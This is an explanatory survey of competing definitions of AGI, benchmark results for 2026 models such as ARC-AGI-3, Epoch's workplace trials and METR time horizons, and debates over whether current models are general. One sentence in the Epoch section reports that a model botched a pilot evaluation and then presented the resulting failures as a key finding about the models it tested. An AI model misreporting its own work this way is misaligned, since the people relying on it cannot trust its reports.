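The imaginary system's score depends on how much experience it needs to learn a new task within a session, so its middling skill is a poor guide to its score. Forgetting the task afterwards does not lower its score, because the formula assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. Chollet notes that researchers could extend the formula to lifelong learning.

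Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure this kind of intelligence. The original set has 400 training puzzles and 600 for evaluation, 200 of them private. Each puzzle illustrates its hidden rule with about three pairs of grids. The grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The solver gets three attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. Its score is the share of puzzles it solves.

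That score leaves out most of the formula. ARC is designed to hold priors and experience constant instead of measuring them. Its puzzles avoid language and assume only the knowledge of objects, goals, counting and geometry that Chollet considers close to innate in humans. Solvers get only a few examples of each rule, and the private puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar to developers. If a developer produces a huge number of similar puzzles for practice, a high score no longer shows efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such a test may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

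### Economically valuable work

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives no formula or scoring rule. The definition sets a threshold on results, and systems that only partly meet it do not count as AGI.

"Most" could refer to hours or to pay. Suppose an economy has ten occupations with equal numbers of workers, and the six worst-paid earn 30% of all wages. A system that outperforms people only in those six does so for most of the work measured by hours, but only 30% measured by pay. The definition also leaves unclear whether the system has to outperform average workers or the best ones, and whether physical work counts. Because it refers to "systems", a large collection of narrow programs might satisfy it even if none of them was general.

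*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to equating AGI with economic value, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. It cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focus less on a future AGI than the company's 2018 charter did.

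The imaginary system fails OpenAI's definition because it seldom outperforms trained workers. Its forgetting matters only because many jobs are hard to do well without remembering previous days.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. The levels rise from "emerging" and "competent" to "expert" (at least as good as 90% of skilled adults), "virtuoso" (99%) and "superhuman" (better than all humans). A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. They rate narrow systems separately, and class the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a virtuoso.

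The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists six principles behind these levels. One is to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. Another is to focus on potential instead of deployment, so a system can qualify even if nobody has deployed it. A third is to include cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills, but not physical tasks.

Under Morris and colleagues' definition, the imaginary system is an "emerging AGI". This is the only one of these definitions with a named category for weakly general systems in which they are called AGI. But Morris and colleagues do not fix a list of tasks, and the rating can depend on which tasks are tested. Suppose the imaginary system matches the median skilled adult on four tasks out of ten. That falls short of "most", so it is still rated emerging. If the testers drop three of the tasks it fails, it passes four out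 of seven and is rated competent, although its abilities have not changed.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade breadth separately. An agent at the fourth of their five levels can operate successfully in most human cognitive domains. The imaginary system might reach that level if average performance counts as success.

### The AGI score

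Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this standard into ten abilities, worth 10 points each. The abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from statistical patterns in human test scores.

| Ability | Parts and their points |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 |
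| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact recall 3 |
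| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each |

The points add up to a score out of 100, and only 100 counts as AGI. Few graduates would reach it, because it requires proficiency in everything on the list. The list leaves out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains, such as smell, touch and movement, that appear in the psychology behind the score but not in the score itself.

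Suppose the imaginary system earns 6 points for each of nine abilities and none for long-term memory storage. Its score is 54, so it is a little over halfway to AGI. If it could store long-term memories as well as it does everything else, it would score 60.

Six points seem too few for the ability to remember anything new. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that under equal weights a system could earn 9 points for speed with no long-term memory storage, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90 without memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten results alongside the total. They also describe their weights as one of many reasonable choices.

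*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the ten results differently, using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

Each s is the percentage score for one ability. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and the imaginary system gets 54. When p is 0.5 it gets 48.6, and as p approaches 0 its score falls to 0. A system that scored 54 on every ability would get 54 at every value of p. Lower values of p penalise severe gaps, sometimes too heavily. A person with profound amnesia may still be able to converse, reason and solve problems, so a score of zero would be absurd.

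Tests designed for people also rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter note that a computer could get a respectable IQ score using programs written for common types of question, yet be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions that a developer might have trained the system on.

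### Cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy omits the total. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the number to ten. They leave speed off the list but recommend measuring it separately.

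Their procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

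The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues do not call either system AGI, or even one at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They also acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google DeepMind launched a public competition to help fill these gaps.

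The imaginary system would score near the median on most faculties and far below it on memory. Its learning score would depend on when the testers checked. If they taught it a card game and tested it ten minutes later, it might do as well as most people, but if they waited until the next session, it would have retained nothing.

Its result for memory could also depend on its harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it has and what it remembers. Suppose engineers add a notebook that the system reads at the start of every session. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its notebook, because they count built-in tools as part of it. They admit this is a little like calling people more intelligent when they have a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds, which they say can create an illusion of generality. They accept that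 a separate memory module could provide real long-term memory, so they would have to decide whether the notebook qualified.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, want to abandon the term AGI, partly because they do not consider humans general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they propose replacing it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at every task people can do and adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills.

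The required breadth is not entirely clear. The summary of the idea covers only the important things that humans can do, while the formal definition covers every human task. "Utility" is also undefined, so it is unclear which tasks beyond human ability count.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a good definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing ones fail at least one of these criteria. They call the Legg-Hutter approach infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. But that theorem concerns an unweighted average over all problems, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight. Their measure also gives credit for partial success, so it doesn't require any agent to do well in every environment.

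The objection to OpenAI's definition is that testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. This is fair, but it also applies to SAI, because nobody can check that a system adapts to any human task without trying many of them.

Measuring speed can also hide how much practice a system needs. Suppose a program needs 100,000 practice games to master a new board game but plays them in an hour, while a person needs 50 games over a month. The program learns faster, but the person learns far more from each game. By Chollet's standard, the person would be more intelligent if both started with similar knowledge. Speed may matter most to someone who wants the job done, but it depends partly on hardware and helps little where practice is slow or dangerous.

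The imaginary system is not an SAI. It might adapt quickly within a session, but it could never learn a skill that takes longer than one session.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Definition | Graded or threshold | Present skill or learning | Human yardstick | Verdict on the imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter measure | Graded | Both | None | A positive score, with no pass mark |
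| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Graded | Learning | Human tasks and innate knowledge | Depends on how efficiently it learns within a session |
| OpenAI's charter | Threshold | Present skill | Better than humans at most valuable work | Not AGI |
| Levels of AGI | Graded, in steps | Mostly present skill | Percentiles of skilled adults | Emerging AGI |
| AGI score | Graded, with AGI at 100 | Mostly present skill | A well-educated adult | 54 out of 100, so not AGI |
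| Cognitive profile | Graded, with no pass mark | Both | A representative sample of adults | Near the median, with a severe weakness in memory |
| SAI | Threshold, plus a measure of speed | Learning | Better than humans at every human task | Not SAI |

Much of the disagreement is about where to draw a line. The same system is an emerging AGI on one definition and 46 points short of AGI on another, and both descriptions of its abilities could be accurate. Forecasting questions, such as those on the website Metaculus, need a threshold so that someone can settle them. A graded measure is more useful for research on what training produces, because it can show the improvement from more varied training in agents like AdA, all of which fall below a high threshold.

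Two possible improvements to the imaginary system show how much weight each definition gives to learning. Suppose engineers raise its skill to the level of the median professional on most tasks but don't fix its memory. It becomes a competent AGI in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, but its AGI score still can't exceed 90. Its skill-acquisition efficiency might not change at all, because the extra skill could come entirely from built-in knowledge. If the engineers fix its memory instead, it probably remains an emerging AGI, but its cognitive profile no longer includes its worst weakness and SAI becomes at least possible.

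Repairing the memory would not change the score under Chollet's formula either, even though the formula measures learning. Picking up a new task quickly and retaining it afterwards are different abilities. In-context learning provides only the first, so anyone who says a language model can or cannot learn needs to specify which ability they mean.

The choice of definition affects the biological evidence most. A crow would score almost nothing under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whose examples are in English, and it would not meet a definition based on outperforming humans at paid work. By human standards, evolution has produced general intelligence once, or a few times if extinct relatives such as Neanderthals count. The Legg-Hutter measure would give crows and octopuses positive scores, and Chollet's formula could too if the evaluator chose tasks that suited them. Chollet still defends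 judging AI by human tasks, arguing that they are the only range people can currently assess in a meaningful way. This is a good practical reason to test machines on human tasks, but not a reason to think that an animal or machine with a different range of abilities is narrow.

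## What tests show about the breadth of current systems

By late 2026, the best AI models could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but much of their office and research work still fell short of professional standards. How general they look depends heavily on the choice of test and on the supporting software the model is given.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, consists of 135 small, hand-designed, turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The score depends on both what a player completes and how few actions it takes, so brute-force trial and error scores poorly.

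In spring 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on the game-based test ARC-AGI-3, with 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 replays, reports that the models most often identified what an action did but couldn't use this to work out how the game worked. Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one control rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. The models also treated new games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply.

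By November, models from three companies had nearly perfect scores. Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also covers the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
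| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the figures include only the players who finished it, which makes the comparison harder for the model. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

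Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It used a compact code it made up for the game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned. In a separate setup that let it run programs, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added tools to handle combat and predict patrol movements. It also wrote a tool to check its predictions against what happened. These tools amount, quite literally, to a world model, which the spring models had failed to build.

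The number of actions measures only how much experience a system needs, whereas Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge it starts with. The results therefore show that Astra learns new games of this kind very quickly, but not how much its training had prepared it for them.

### Two harnesses, two scores

Astra's two scores come from the same model in different harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one request to the next. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

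| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. On the games it solved in both setups, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

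TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. The November scores call for the same caution. They probably come from a harness like the adapter, since ARC Prize's list gives the GPT-6 family 99.95%.

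The standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all run under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for judging what a system can learn. It uses features available to any developer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. A harness that gave hints about the games would be less fair, because people would have supplied part of the solution.

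The gap also means that a low score can understate a model's ability. TNW reports that with a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. Some of the apparent progress between July and November may therefore come from better memory and tools rather than better networks.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI under either harness. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that range of skills, since they have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. When it launched the test, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards.

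### Other tests

Astra's gains were much less uniform than the ARC-AGI-3 result might suggest. OpenAI published these scores alongside those of its previous model:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
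| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |

On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad index, Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor 60.9. TNW reports that in the firm's tests Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but got worse at banking support and scientific programming. A model can thus get much better at one kind of task while its average across many kinds barely changes.

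AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence over several decades, including Alan Turing's imitation game and a test in which a robot must make coffee in a strange kitchen. Some of these tests have never been run on Astra, and for the imitation game the paper's table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Its example is a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model at OpenAI produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. A company's models may together cover a wider range than any one of them does, so combining their results can overstate the breadth of a single system.

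A low test score may only mean that the test is hard. Two tests of professional work from autumn 2026 produced very different top scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. On one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which covers multi-hour tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting, the best model scored 75.5%. Both tests include law and finance, so the gap must come largely from the choice of tasks and the strictness of the marking, and neither score can be read as the share of professional work that AI can do.

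GDPx also deliberately leaves out fields such as government and insurance, because it is meant to track the areas where its designers expect AI to be most valuable. That aim is sensible for investors, but it makes the test a poor sample of human work.

### Work at Epoch AI

One way to avoid the problem of arbitrary difficulty is to judge a model's work by the standard an employer already applies to people. Epoch AI did this in October, when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

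The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models still failed, since a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so the score does not mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

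The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style, but still put so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

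In November, newer models led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

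The result "none on any task" makes the models look weaker than they are, because Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks they can't do. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation, so it provides little evidence about other work, such as nursing or bookkeeping. But it is good evidence that models with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 still lack abilities that a competent colleague has.

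### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures models by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and the model itself may take far more or less time than its horizon.

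When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

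Half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher reliability. For GPT-5, from 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 137)<sup>0.81</sup>)

Here t is the task's length in minutes. The formula gives a reliability of about 26% for an eight-hour task, 90% for a task of about 9 minutes, and 99% for one of about half a minute. The last figure is only an extrapolation, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it properly would take many more tasks, all very short. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model's 80% horizon would be about 5 hours.

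A 50% success rate could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it can do half the tasks and not the others. METR found a mixture of the two when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the shortfall was therefore a lack of breadth, which running the model again would not have fixed.

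The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times entered the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a slight change in ability could move GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes a long way.

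METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, unlike most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert other benchmark scores into time horizons, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy.

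Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. These results agree with Epoch's, which makes it less likely that either organisation happened to choose unsuitable tasks.

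### Scores out of 100 for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues measure breadth by adding up scores for different abilities, on a scale where a well-educated adult totals 100. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, at 27 and GPT-5 at 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* penalises such gaps and puts GPT-5 at about 24.

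These scores predate Astra and its rivals. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that newer models would gain points for on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 got 7 out of 10. Memory is harder to predict, because a model whose reasoning is preserved during a game might still be unable to remember a colleague's preferences a month later.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers can also ask whether all these scores reflect one underlying ability. They usually use factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

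Researchers first give many models the same tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Suppose the correlations are 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and reading, and 0.56 between coding and reading. Researchers then give each test a loading, which is its correlation with a hidden factor common to all the tests, so that multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them. Here the loadings are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains. The three squares average about 0.65, so the factor explains about 65% of the variation across the tests.

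Three tests can't show whether a single factor is enough, because some set of loadings will usually fit their correlations. A fourth test provides a check. If its loading is 0.6 and reading's is 0.7, the correlation between them should be about 0.42. An actual correlation of 0.7 would mean that the two tests share something the others do not, and the analysis would need a second factor.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied this method to 591 language models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the analysis found a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning competence gained from studying the material.

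Epoch's benchmark index relies on a similar idea. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine many tests by giving each model a single capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

The index puts models and tests on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results link them. But the index assumes a single dimension, so producing one number for each model is no evidence of a general factor, though a good fit to the scores would be some evidence.

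The order of the models can change when the index is split by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Overall capability is a useful first guess about a model's rank on a given test, but it can easily give the wrong order when two models are close.

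A general factor might also come from the way companies build models. Suppose that on each of two tests, small models score either 20 or 30 at random, and large models score either 70 or 80 at random. Among models of the same size, a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. If half the models are large, the correlation between the two tests across all the models is still 0.96, because large models do better on both. Ilić and Gignac did find that larger models had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns.

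Shared training data could have the same effect. A company that spends more on data usually buys more mathematics, code and science at once, so its models improve at all three even if nothing learned from one helps with another. Many public models are also modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent pieces of evidence.

These objections seriously weaken the case that a network contains one general ability. They matter less for predicting the effects of further training, because larger models trained on more data tend to improve across the board, whatever the mechanism. Experiments would be more conclusive than further correlations. For example, researchers could hold model size constant, add training data in one subject, and see whether scores rise in unrelated ones. As with crows, though, even a strong general factor wouldn't show how many kinds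 of task any one model can handle.

### From tested tasks to new ones

A test score supports firm conclusions about tasks drawn from the same source. If a model passes 100 tasks chosen at random from a large collection, it is reasonable to expect few failures in the rest, because a model with a failure rate of 3% or more would pass all 100 less than 5% of the time. This reasoning does not apply to tasks from other sources.

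How well a test score predicts performance on other tasks has to be found by testing, and the results so far are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, even though the same organisation built both tests and both rely on simple concepts that most people share. The main difference is that ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to explore and act.

One reason for such gaps is that companies train models heavily on tasks they can score automatically. In a study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. A model's results on checkable tasks are therefore likely to be better than its results elsewhere. Test designers create the opposite bias by writing new tests around tasks that current models do badly.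 The same model can therefore score well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, without either being a fair sample of what people might ask it to do.

Examining how a system succeeds can reveal misunderstandings that its score doesn't show. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions, but its written reasoning showed that it wrongly believed clicking teleported its character. The mistake happened not to matter on that level, but the second level required the real rule, which involved pushing shapes into place, and the model never recovered.

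## Arguments over whether broad but limited systems are general

The best models of late 2026 learn unfamiliar games faster than most people, but still produce office work that a manager would send back. Some writers think these models already have general intelligence, while others think they lack something essential. A good way to test whether a proposed ingredient is essential is to ask whether people and animals have it. A requirement that would exclude most humans is too strict for general intelligence in the usual sense.

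### Language as a gateway to other tasks

The case for counting broad but limited systems as general goes back to October 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, predicted that people would eventually recognise the best models of the time as the first true examples of AGI. According to Musser, they based their argument on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) similarly contrasts language models with earlier systems such as AlphaGo, each of which had a particular purpose.

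Agüera y Arcas explains this by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader ability. The phrase echoes computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. People can put almost any intellectual task into words. Predicting the next word after "The capital of Peru is" requires some knowledge of geography, and predicting the next move in a written chess game requires some knowledge of chess.

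Musser points out that human language doesn't work this way, since people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. That is a reasonable answer, because the claim is about networks trained on text and could be true of them even if it is false of people.

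The word "masters" is a bigger problem. Suppose one word in a million in the training text is a chess move that only a strong player could predict. If a network gives these moves a probability of 1% where a strong player would give 50%, its loss on each move is higher than the player's by log<sub>2</sub>(50), or about 5.6 bits. Averaged over the text, that is less than six millionths of a bit per word, so a network can predict text very well and still play chess very badly. Training on prediction also rewards the network for writing what people typically write, which may not be the best answer.

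Partial mastery of language therefore brings breadth without guaranteeing any particular level of ability. Norvig seems to accept this. Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* quotes him as writing that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", much as general-purpose computing arrived with the ENIAC in 1945. The comparison works if today's models mostly need more of the abilities they already have. Those who argue that these models are not general mostly reject that premise.

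### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case for counting broad but limited systems as general. They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argue that people infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads, so the same evidence should count for machines.

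Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is too demanding a requirement for general intelligence.

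They also hold that general intelligence comes in degrees, and that children, average adults and Einstein all have it, at different levels and with different strengths. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. To cover every exchange of 1,000 characters, with 30 characters to choose from, the table would need about 10<sup>1477</sup> entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replies that size doesn't matter to the logical point, and he is right that behaviour does not strictly guarantee intelligence. But no real system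 can be such a table, so the example leaves open what best explains the behaviour of a network that has to answer new questions with limited storage.

Maudlin's other, better argument is that what we know about a system's origins affects what its behaviour shows. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not for someone who knows that people have been making convincing imitations. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly follow a conversation about dinner, because human abilities tend to come together. But a model trained on thousands of law exams might lack the other abilities that usually go with passing one. Chen and colleagues are right to use behaviour as evidence, but the same behaviour can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine than from a person, so testers need to sample a machine's abilities more widely.

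The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* questions whether human-level intelligence is a single thing that can be inferred. The post describes it as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Each objection below concerns a different part of that tangle.

### Uneven and unreliable ability

Models can do very well at one task and very badly at another that looks easier, a pattern often called jagged intelligence. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who in 2023 compared the new chatbots to a space alien that could suddenly talk to us.

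*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. They argue that models are brittle, sensitive to the wording of a request and inconsistent outside carefully prepared tests. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

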